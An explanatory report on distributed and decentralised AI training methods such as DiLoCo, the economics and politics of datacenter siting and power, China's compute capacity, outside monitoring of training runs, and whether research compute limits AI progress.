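Copies of a model that train separately on different text learn different things, and Douillard and colleagues found that their changes to the weights are nearly perpendicular. If M perpendicular changes each have length R, their average has length R/√M. With 16 copies, the average change is a quarter as long as each copy's own, so an outer learning rate that suits two copies is too low for 16.

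The proposed remedy is to average the lengths and directions of the copies' changes separately, which keeps the combined change about as long as the individual ones. With 16 copies of a 2-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5 and on vision benchmarks from 28.2 to 33.6. Eight copies with the same remedy scored 54.4 on text and 37.6 on vision, so 16 copies matched eight on text but still did worse on vision.

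Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that training with eight copies of a model instead of one takes 1.5 times as much compute to reach the same loss. If each further eightfold increase added the same penalty, 10,000 copies would need six times as much compute as one. This extrapolates far beyond the data, which stop at eight copies of fairly small models.

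Companies with a few large sites can largely avoid the problem. The chips within a site can still train in lockstep as one copy, so a company with four sites needs only four copies, even if it has a million chips. A project with thousands of volunteers can keep the number of copies low only if the volunteers split each copy between them.

### Training through failures

Ordinary DiLoCo saves bandwidth but makes every site wait for the slowest one at each exchange. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, removes that wait. Separate groups of chips, called *learners*, each train a copy of the model. A central program, the *syncer*, runs on ordinary processors, collects fragments of these copies and sends back combined versions. If a learner fails, the syncer continues without it.

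The syncer can proceed as soon as one learner has reported, but it uses any spare time to wait for others. It then weights each learner's contribution by

w = tokens × (tokens / steps)

A learner that processed 8 million tokens in four steps, or 2 million per step, gets a weight of 8 × 2 = 16. One that lost half its chips and processed only 4 million tokens in four steps gets 4 × 1 = 4. A learner that has been absent for a long time copies the current parameters and optimiser state from a healthy one.

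Douillard and colleagues simulated failures on very large clusters, assuming that each chip fails once a year on average. The table gives the resulting goodput:

| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockstep, stopping at each failure | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Lockstep, continuing without the failed part | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
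| 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

The simulation's assumed failure rate is high. After fixes, Meta's Muse Wonder run had about one interruption per GPU every six years. At that rate, a million GPUs would fail about as often as 160,000 chips in the simulation. If recovery took tens of seconds, as Google assumes, lockstep training that can drop failed parts would have a goodput of nearly 88%, and eight learners about 98%. That gain is still valuable on a million GPUs, but it's much smaller than the difference between 58% and 88%.

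Douillard and colleagues measured the effect on quality by training a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens while simulating the failures of a 1.2-million-chip cluster. The experiments actually used on the order of a thousand chips. The model averaged 69.8 on text and 58.6 on vision, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training without failures.

In shorter runs without failures, text scores were similar at 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, but Decoupled DiLoCo's vision scores were 0.8 to 2.1 points lower at all three sizes. More training may remove that gap, since a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 1.3 trillion tokens did slightly better with Decoupled DiLoCo on both text and vision tests.

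Google also tried the method over real distances, training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners spread across four regions of the United States. The links between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, according to Google DeepMind (2026). Training ran at about the same speed as in a single datacenter. Ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than ten times slower, though Douillard and colleagues call that comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning such a run would arrange more bandwidth.

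Mixed hardware is also less of a problem. In a test with two types of TPU, the slowest learners were 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added further random variation. Waiting for all eight learners at each exchange reduced goodput to 84%. Waiting for only one kept goodput at 100%, but the average vision score fell from 37.6 to 25.7. When the syncer used its spare time to wait for more learners, goodput stayed at 100% and the score recovered to 37.0.

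Learners can also join for a few hours and then leave, which suits the serving chips that are idle at night. In another test, a run with four learners had four more available for half of its total computation, and it finished in 75% of the original time. Ordinary training took 102%, because moving the model to the new chips and exchanging gradients with them took enough time to cancel the benefit.

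### Does the damage appear later?

A small hidden defect in a pretrained model could become important during fine-tuning. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, using nanochat, a compact open-source program that covers every stage of building a chatbot. They trained a 550-million-parameter model in three ways: ordinary data parallelism throughout, eight DiLoCo copies throughout, and DiLoCo for pretraining followed by ordinary training.

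After fine-tuning, the ordinary model answered 33.0% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The DiLoCo model scored 24.7% and the mixed one 24.5%, no better than guessing, since each question has four options. On easy science questions, the ordinary model scored 43.6%, the DiLoCo model 24.0% and the mixed one 24.7%. Acker and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo had changed the model's internal representations in a way that later training could not repair.

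A simpler explanation is that the DiLoCo model was already clearly worse before fine-tuning, with a loss about 0.15 to 0.20 higher. Charles and colleagues found a gap of only 0.045 for a model of the same size with the same number of copies. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different data and Acker's team exchanged changes every 100 steps rather than 30. Still, a gap three or four times as large suggests that the settings suited nanochat badly.

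Douillard and colleagues make a similar argument in reply, and they fine-tuned their own 5-billion-parameter models to check:

| Pretraining method | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | GMMLU (many languages) | GSM8K (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.4 | 42.3 | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 18.6 | 43.3 | 35.4 | 22.6 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo with simulated failures | 18.3 | 42.4 | 28.7 | 22.0 |

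No model collapsed in Google's test. The two DiLoCo models' mathematics scores differ by almost seven points, so DiLoCo's lead in mathematics may be partly luck. Both trailed by about three points on knowledge, which could be a real drawback. On balance, the collapse in nanochat looks like a failure of one poorly matched setup. But Google's test used only light fine-tuning, and neither study included the long reinforcement learning that leading laboratories now use.

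### From small tests to large runs

Training a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²² FLOP. The middle estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is nearly 7,000 times that. Most published trends favour larger models, but the four-copy results at 4 billion and 10 billion parameters show that a trend can flatten soon after the last carefully tuned experiment.

Researchers have used methods of this kind on some bigger models. DiLoCoX, a 2025 variant of DiLoCo, works with models of more than 100 billion parameters. In November 2026, the company Core Automation reported that it had trained a mixture-of-experts model of about 32 billion parameters on two sites some 9,000 miles apart, joined by a 25-gigabit-per-second link. At 2 bytes per parameter, that model's gradient is 64 gigabytes, which takes about 20 seconds to send, while a signal covers the distance in about 0.07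 seconds. Bandwidth was therefore a much tighter limit than distance, and methods like DiLoCo reduce the bandwidth needed.

Runs like these show that the engineering works on large models. To measure the loss in quality, a laboratory would have to train a second model the same way at a single site. Doing that at full scale is expensive, which is presumably why the careful comparisons stop at around 10 billion parameters.

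### Training over the public internet

Low-communication methods matter most to groups that can't buy fibre. Companies such as Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research want to pool spare chips from many owners for training runs larger than any one owner could afford.

A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that at this speed, ordinary data parallelism with 32-bit gradients would take eight days for each of DeepSeek-V3's 235,000 updates, or about 5,000 years in total.

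Prime Intellect used the basic methods to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens, which took 6 × 10²² FLOP. The participants trained separately for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, and then spent 7 minutes exchanging their changes as 8-bit numbers, so communication took about 16% of the time. Epoch estimates that the model is roughly as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which came out around the same time and took a similar amount of compute, so the method doesn't seem to have wasted much compute.

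Later projects compress the changes further. *Sparsification* sends only the most important numbers, and *error feedback* saves the rest and adds them to later exchanges, so small changes eventually get through. Covenant-72B combined these methods with DiLoCo. Epoch estimates that sending a quarter of the numbers at 4 bits each would have let INTELLECT-1's network train a model eight times as large, with 64 times the compute. Overlapping the exchanges with training could quadruple that compute to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but nobody has yet shown that all these methods work together at that scale.

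Pluralis uses pipeline parallelism instead, so each participant holds only a few layers, and a home computer can help train a model far too large for its own memory. Doubling a model's width doubles the activations that participants must send but quadruples the computation on them, so communication takes up a smaller share of training time for larger models. Pluralis also compresses the activations up to a hundredfold, and it has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way.

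Epoch concludes that bandwidth probably won't stop decentralised training projects from growing. Finding enough chips is the harder problem. The compute used in decentralised runs has grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold a year for the largest runs overall. But at the end of 2025, the largest decentralised runs had used only 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than the largest centralised runs. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up around the middle of 2031.

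Epoch doubts that the faster trend can last that long, and it compares several possible sources of compute:

| Network or resource | Size | What it could train |
|---|---|---|
| Templar, the largest active network in December 2025 | 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | About 1/300 of what a leading datacenter could |
| Folding@home, a volunteer project on proteins, at its peak | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days |
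| Bitcoin's mining equipment | $30 billion | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, if the same money bought AI chips |
| All AI chips in the world | 15.7 million H100-equivalents | Far more than any single run, but most are in use |

The Bitcoin comparison is the most optimistic and probably the least realistic. Miners spent that money because the network pays them directly, and a training project would have to offer participants a comparable return. Folding@home relied on goodwill, and matching its compute would allow a training run about the size of the original GPT-4's. From these comparisons, Epoch estimates that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, which would support three to six more years of rapid growth. It still thinks they are unlikely to gather enough compute for a frontier training run this decade.

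The 2026 runs are consistent with this. Covenant-72B took about 4.7 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 but within the range that decentralised projects had already reached. Agora's model was much smaller. Neither run was 20 times larger than the previous record, though two projects are too few to show that growth has slowed.

The builders' strongest argument is that they need only a small part of a very large stock of chips. One percent of Epoch's figure of 15.7 million H100-equivalents would be 157,000, about half of what the largest datacenter held at the time. But owners of modern chips can usually rent them out, so a project has to outbid other customers or find hardware that nobody else wants. Prime Intellect itself trained INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster.

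Leading laboratories have little reason to train over the public internet, since they can afford datacenters that use chips more efficiently. Google and Meta study low-communication methods partly to keep training through failures and to use older hardware. Smaller developers could still train over the internet and release open models moderately behind the frontier. Epoch points out that this would limit any regulation that depends on finding training runs in large datacenters, because a run spread across thousands of small owners' machines is much harder to locate.

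## Where does this lead companies to build datacenters?

Most research compute goes to jobs that could run at separate sites, yet companies are building campuses that draw a gigawatt, about as much as a large nuclear reactor supplies. The best reason to build them is that one large site can run any job, including a final training run. The same companies also look for much smaller sites wherever they can get power soon, because grid connections and local opposition can delay a large campus for years.

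Engineers usually describe a site's size by its power. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that each H100 needs about 1,700 watts at peak, including its share of networking and cooling. At that rate:

| Job or site | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A small ablation | 8 | 14 kilowatts |
| The run that fitted at neither East nor West | 6,000 | 10 megawatts |
| A 25-megawatt site | 15,000 | 25 megawatts |
| GPT-4.5's final run (middle estimate) | 65,000 | 110 megawatts |
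| A one-gigawatt campus | 590,000 | 1,000 megawatts |

A datacenter can therefore be far too small to make the news and still hold a training run of several thousand chips.

### What a large campus offers

Final runs use a small share of a company's compute over a year, but the company has to plan for the peak. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 chips and uses 60,000 of them for a 60-day final run. The run takes only a tenth of the year's chip-time, but for two months the laboratory needs 60,000 chips that can work together. If they are on one campus, it can use them for ablations and rollouts during the other ten months. If its chips are scattered over dozens of sites, it may not be able to do the final run.

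OpenAI's spending in 2024 suggests a more modest need for concentrated compute. By the middle estimate, GPT-4.5's training run used less than a quarter of the chips that the company's R&D budget could have rented, and those used were spread over several clusters. That justifies building one or two sites of around a hundred megawatts, but not putting all of a company's chips in one place.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* (2025) infers from the push for giant sites that splitting a training run must be much less efficient. NVIDIA's test between Chicago and Virginia lost less than 4% in efficiency, so the inference looks weak for companies with good fibre. They may instead want a site that will suit whatever training method comes next.

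Scale should also make each chip cheaper to house, because one substation, one repair crew and one set of guards can serve the whole campus. The saving is probably small next to the price of the chips. In Epoch's 10-gigawatt design, the buildings cost $90 billion and the GPU racks $150 billion, so if small sites cost 20% more to build per megawatt, the total would rise by only 7.5%. For a 25-megawatt site, the extra cost would be about $45 million. The chips inside would rent for about $21 million a month at $2 per chip-hour, so the small site would make up the difference if it opened roughly two months sooner. (This flatters the small site somewhat, since a company that has to wait can also put off buying the chips.)

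A large campus can also buy the output of a whole power station. Amazon contracted for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant beside its Pennsylvania campus. Epoch AI explained such deals mainly as a way to save on grid connections and guarantee supply. Two utilities challenged Amazon's deal, arguing that it let the company avoid a fair share of the grid's costs. In 2024, developers quoted in Data Center Frontier's *The Gigawatt Data Center Campus is Coming* argued that very large campuses would make it easier to use new technology and renewable power, though they had a financial interest in selling campuses.

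Very large models need tightly linked chips even to answer questions, but not enough of them to fill a campus. ByteDance's test used 16 GPUs per trillion parameters. At that ratio, a model with 200 trillion parameters would need about 3,000 GPUs, which would draw roughly 5 megawatts.

Security is a better reason to concentrate, since keeping copies of the newest model at forty sites means securing more doors and trusting more staff and landlords than keeping it at one. A laboratory could generate rollouts at a few trusted sites and send only small experiments elsewhere, although even those would reveal something about its training methods. Anthropic's use of several suppliers suggests that a leading laboratory will accept some of this risk. If all the work is on one campus, however, a single fire or failed substation can stop it.

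### Finding the power

Epoch AI forecast in 2024 that a single American campus could get 1 to 5 gigawatts of power by 2030, and that one company's network of sites could get 2 to 45. Its central estimate for the network was 8 gigawatts. Epoch assumed that AI datacenters in the United States would have about 30 gigawatts, that the largest company would hold a third of that, and that the company would use 80% of its share for one training run.

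So far, single sites have kept growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch put the current largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at 946 megawatts in September 2026. If the trend continued, the largest site would reach 5 gigawatts around September 2028, well before the date in the forecast.

Many large projects are late, however. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly been looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts to meet immediate demand while their gigawatt projects lag (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*). This suggests that small sites are useful now, but not that either company prefers them, since both are still building the large ones.

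Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own electricity. *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers* (Lorica, 2026) cites a report that Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on gas-fired generators with a capacity of 1.7 gigawatts, or $2 million per megawatt. Neighbours often object to such generators. xAI faces two unresolved lawsuits, one over turbines it allegedly ran without permits and another over noise and vibration.

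Going without the grid is riskier still. In Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026), the energy investor Jigar Shah predicts that much of the announced off-grid capacity will never appear. Christian Okoye, who runs Occam Edge, says that power engineers doubt off-grid sites will meet their reliability targets and that investors may refuse to back such sites. An unreliable power supply would do the most harm to a lockstep training run, while rollouts and ablations would lose only the work at the affected site.

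### Forty small sites

Lorica considers replacing a one-gigawatt campus with forty 25-megawatt sites, an idea he found in CNBC's reporting on the American grid. Each site would use existing spare capacity on the grid.

EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, is studying datacenters of 5 to 20 megawatts at or near substations with spare capacity. Its partners are NVIDIA, the warehouse owner Prologis and the datacenter builder InfraPartners. They planned a pilot of roughly 25 sites, according to PC Gamer, and would shift work between sites as the load on each substation changes. The pilot would total at most about half a gigawatt, and EPRI intends the sites for inference, not training.

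A region with spare capacity may not have it at every connection point. Lorica cites a simulation in San Francisco in which two AI sites with a combined 11 megawatts overloaded a transformer. In another model, a 25-megawatt site near Houston had plenty of power at night and almost none on summer afternoons. Spare capacity also affects other customers' bills. One study found that adding a 500-megawatt customer lowered existing customers' rates by about 6% where the grid had room and raised them by about 3% where it didn't.

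Small sites can also fall under the rules for large ones. Lorica cites an analysis of 55 utility pricing plans, half of which set the threshold for a large customer at 25 megawatts or lower. In parts of the eastern United States, a new rule combines related facilities within a mile of each other once their total reaches 50 megawatts. A company could avoid that by spacing its sites farther apart, but it would need more land deals and more fibre.

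Forty sites would also be poorly suited to one enormous training run. Together they would hold about 590,000 H100s, which would finish a 60-million-token step of the trillion-parameter model in less than a tenth of a second. But if the sites trained in lockstep, each would have to send nearly 4 terabytes per step, which takes 0.6 seconds over a fibre pair. If each site instead trained its own copy of the model, as in DiLoCo, there would be forty copies, and losses already began to rise at four.

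Results from training across fewer sites are mixed. Lorica notes that Core Automation reported slightly better results than its baseline when it trained across two distant sites. An experiment on three supercomputers, however, produced a worse model than centralised training. The two used different models and methods, so comparing them supports few conclusions.

Medium-sized sites may work better than very large or very small ones. Epoch's 10-gigawatt design used gas plants with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Each plant's spare capacity could power 175,000 to 470,000 H100s, enough for several training runs the size of GPT-4.5's at once. A company would need only two or three such sites to match a one-gigawatt campus.

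### Votes against datacenters

Datacenters lost 40 of 41 ballot votes in the American elections of November 2026, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports that the votes took place in ten states and that voters worried about electricity bills, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution to these concerns.

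The election results in Texas could affect far more datacenter capacity than any town's vote. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could meet to pass restrictions. The state's senator-elect, James Talarico, wants to end a sales tax exemption for datacenters that Good Jobs First projects will cost nearly $3.3 billion.

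Electricity is a large part of the dispute. In at least four states, very large datacenters use 10% or more of the electricity sold, according to *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* (Aldern, 2026). In Minnesota, Attorney General Keith Ellison argues that Google's power deal for a huge site in the small city of Pine Island could cost other customers millions of dollars. Google and the utility, Xcel Energy, deny this (MPR News, *Ellison*, 2026).

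Smaller sites might annoy each community less, but a company would need permission from many more communities. Suppose it applies to build forty 25-megawatt sites, and each application has an independent 90% chance of success. The chance that all forty are approved is only 1.5%, but on average 36 would be, for a total of 900 megawatts. A single campus with the same odds would be either approved in full or blocked. Many sites are therefore less risky for a company that can use whatever capacity it gets, as it can for ablations, rollouts and serving. The sites would also have to be in different states, because a statewide pause would block every site in that state.

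### Where the chips are now

About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

China's share of datacenters of all kinds is much larger than its share of AI compute. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts 56 gigawatts of datacenter capacity in the United States and over 24 in China, which has more than 1,000 facilities. The rest of the Asia-Pacific region has about 15, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa together have about 14. The United States has a little over twice China's datacenter capacity but about seven times its AI compute, which suggests that China is short of chips more than of buildings or electricity.

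The same gap exists between the biggest sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares Colossus 2 with Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same work. Two other Chinese sites probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

| Site | Power for computing equipment | H100-equivalents |
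|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 946 megawatts | About 1.1 million |
| Horinger, November 2026 | 170 megawatts | 81,000 |
| Horinger, early 2028 (projected) | 351 megawatts | 141,000 |

The power figures for Horinger come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much computation per megawatt as Horinger, because NVIDIA's newest chips are more efficient than Huawei's.

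Even Colossus 2 holds less than a tenth of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's database covers 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of the total, or about half a percent each on average. Gigawatt campuses are therefore exceptions, and most chips are probably at much smaller sites.

### What China's smaller sites allow

A site the size of Horinger, with 81,000 H100-equivalents, could match the middle estimate for GPT-4.5's training compute, about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in 100 days at 30% utilisation. It could also run ablations, data generation and rollouts on a large scale, since these need far fewer chips at once.

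Larger final runs would be a problem. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take all of Horinger about 16 months, while Colossus 2 could finish it in five weeks. A Chinese company could join several sites with fibre, as Google has done with its own, but it would still need enough chips. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and Cottier and Bye rate each at 0.76 of an H100. Together, those chips would equal about 690,000 H100s, or three fifths of Colossus 2. Chinese companies also own NVIDIA chips, so their total is higher, but the limited supply of Huawei chips shows why better links between sites would give them only limited help.

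Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as NVIDIA, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), which attributes much of the gap to American export controls. The Council on Foreign Relations, which wants to keep the controls, argues that three million imported H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028, and could let it build some of the world's largest AI datacenters. If so, Chinese sites are modest in size mostly because of the chip shortage.

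China has plenty of places to put chips. By 2023 it had 633 large and very large datacenters, according to Hanso's (2025) study of the government's plan to move computing from the crowded east to the west. The developer DeepSeek is building its own site in Inner Mongolia for at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is more chips than Horinger has in operation.

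### What each kind of work needs from a location

| Work | Chips on one fast network | Long-distance fibre | Near users? | Near stored data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablations | 8 to a few thousand | Little | No | A copy of the text is enough |
| Synthetic data | One copy of the model, often 16 or so | Little | No | Only for rewriting huge collections |
| Rollouts | One copy of the model | Gigabits per second | No | Near the machines where agents use their tools |
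| Pretraining and the reinforcement learning trainer | Thousands or more | Terabits per second if split in lockstep | No | Yes for large video collections |
| Serving | One copy of the model | Little | Sometimes | Sometimes, for customers' own files |

None of the research jobs needs to run near a city. Serving users depends on location less than one might expect, because a model usually takes seconds to write an answer, while a signal can cross the country and back in far less time. Lorica reports that Google has routed requests between American and European clusters with less than 1% overhead. Spare power is therefore a better reason than closeness to users for the location of most small sites, except those running services that must respond almost instantly.

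The jobs also differ in how well they tolerate power cuts. California's grid operator has proposed faster connections for customers who agree to use less electricity when the grid is strained. A 25-megawatt site that stops for four hours on each of 60 summer afternoons loses 240 hours, or 2.7% of the year, which is less than it would lose by opening two weeks later. Lorica suspects that batteries will often be more practical than pausing expensive GPUs. That is surely right for customer requests, but a battery may not be worth buying for synthetic data or small ablations, which can stop in the afternoon and resume at night. A site in a lockstep run would need the battery unless the run could continue without that site.

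### What outsiders can see

Cottier and Bye's estimate for Horinger shows how much an outsider can learn about a large site. They counted the cooling units in satellite images, estimated from their types and sizes how much heat the buildings could shed, and calculated the power from that. They excluded one zone because its nearly identical buildings had too few cooling towers for AI chips. Water vapour above a tower and blurred fan blades showed that other buildings were running. They then assumed that the buildings were filled with chips in line with Huawei's sales, allowing four months for delivery. Their 90% interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

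Satellite images show a datacenter's capacity, but not what its chips are doing or who is using them. SpaceX trains its own models at Colossus 2 and rents part of the site to Anthropic, and the cooling towers look the same for both uses. A training run spread over several sites is even harder to attribute, because each site might be working on part of that run or on something else.

Small sites could soon become easier to count. *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that the US Energy Information Administration proposed in November 2026 to survey every datacenter of 1 megawatt or more each year, about 1,400 respondents. This would include a 25-megawatt site, but because the survey concerns energy, it would not identify which company trained which model there.

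Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, worry about "compute structuring", in which a developer splits a training run among several cloud providers so that none sees enough to report. Unusual traffic between sites might reveal this, but infrequent communication makes the pattern harder to detect, and the providers would have to share information to notice it. Kryś and colleagues think compute structuring has become much more feasible but are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. They also expect the companies with the most chips to stay ahead, since communicating less doesn't reduce the computation a model needs.

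The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz are less worried. They told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough datacenters to train a frontier model, however many sites they use, so governments could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud companies know who rents large amounts of computing, and laying fibre between sites is hard to hide. This argument is strongest for synchronized pretraining. Rollouts can use small sites and ordinary connections, so as reinforcement learning takes up more of a model's training, governments can learn less about that training from buildings and cables, and records of who bought or rented the chips become more important.

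## Does research compute, and where it sits, set the pace of progress?

AI models improve because companies train them with more computation and because researchers find methods that get more out of the same computation. Spreading work over many sites can keep training runs growing for a year or so after a single site runs short of power. The effect of spreading work on the search for better methods is harder to judge, because experts disagree about whether laboratories have a greater shortage of experiments or of researchers to design them.

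### Training runs grow, with one exception

The training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Up to GPT-4, each whole-numbered GPT model used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. GPT-5 broke this pattern and very likely used less than GPT-4.5.

Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow it. New methods for "reasoning models" then made post-training far more productive. Epoch estimates that a developer could use a tenth of the pretraining compute and still get the same performance. With round numbers, a model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train now had an equal that cost $22 million. (The tenfold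 saving is a rough figure that varies between benchmarks.)

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch argues that OpenAI lacked the time and experimental compute to do so, because tests on a larger model take longer and cost more, and because Anthropic's coding models were already beating OpenAI's. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 therefore probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, although its final training run took less.

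Epoch expected the exception to be brief. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it started at a hundredth of pretraining compute, it would catch up in eight months, and any further growth would add substantially to total compute. Reflection's Beam had reached that point by 2026, with reinforcement learning taking about three quarters of its chip time.

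### Power, chips, money and builders

A laboratory that can split a run across sites is not limited to the power available at one. Epoch's central forecast is that one company's American network could supply 8 gigawatts in 2030, about eight times the power of today's largest site. If the computation per run grows fivefold a year, runs would need all of that extra power within about 15 months, or somewhat later because newer chips do more computation per watt.

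The supply of chips limits AI research whether the work is concentrated or spread over many sites. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15% to 20%, and the five best-supplied developers less than half. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If those rates continue, two companies that start with a fifth of the world's compute and grow as fast as OpenAI will have 36% after two years and 84% after five.

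At some point, the leading laboratories can grow only as fast as the whole industry. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI were dramatically speeding up economic growth. Otherwise, progress would still continue, because even flat spending adds chips each year and the chips keep improving.

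Location does affect who can use the available chips. A laboratory that can schedule work across many sites can rent capacity that would be useless for one large run, and so use a larger share of the world's chips.

Money seems to be less of a limit for now. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt financing for a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs, which Anthropic leases for five years, and lent about $15.2 billion to build five datacenters.

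Suppliers took on much of the risk. Broadcom, which benefits when Anthropic uses more TPUs, agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the chip loans, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of that debt, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for 2026, but later deals will be much larger. Broadcom and its partners want to support more than 20 gigawatts through 2028, which would cost roughly $700 billion at the same price per gigawatt.

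Spreading compute over several sites helps somewhat with construction. The five datacenters range from 168 to 430 megawatts, and several developers can build them at once, each using power connections and permits it already controls. But five sites need at least as many transformers and electricians per megawatt as one, so adding sites won't help if those run short across the country.

### Are experiments or researchers the bottleneck?

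Research on methods needs compute to run experiments and labour to design, code and interpret them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the process with two equations:

Ȧ = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

F(K, L) = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

A is the quality of a company's algorithms, and Ȧ is how fast it rises. K is research compute, and L is research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it. F combines the two into total research effort, with γ as the weight on compute. θ is a constant, φ describes whether ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work when many researchers work in parallel.

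The dispute is mainly about σ, the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily compute and labour replace each other. If wages doubled relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs would use four times as much compute per researcher with σ = 2. With σ = 0.5, it would use only 1.4 times as much, because its researchers couldn't do much with the extra compute.

The table shows how research effort changes when labour grows and compute doesn't. Both start at one unit and have equal weights (γ = 0.5). At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ).

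| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | None |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below one, there is always a ceiling on the progress that extra labour can bring without more compute. When the elasticity is just below one, the ceiling is so high that a laboratory might not come near it for years. A tenfold increase in labour has fairly similar effects at elasticities between 0.9 and 2.58, and the effects diverge only after much larger increases.

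The elasticity matters most if AI systems take over the research. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would then improve the algorithms further. Forethought, a research organisation, has studied whether this loop could cause a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI advances rapidly without any new chips. In Whitfill and Wu's equations, the loop runs away under these conditions:

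- **σ below 1:** φ > 1
- **σ equal to 1:** φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1
- **σ above 1:** φ + λ > 1

Whitfill and Wu find the condition for σ below 1 implausible, because it would let a constant number of human researchers set off an explosion by themselves. The condition for σ above 1 is easier to meet. For example, φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6 add up to 1.1, which is enough. With σ = 1 and equal weights, the same values give a sum of only 0.8, which is too low.

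### Two estimates that disagree

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined compute and staff between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives σ = 2.58, which would make researchers and compute good substitutes.

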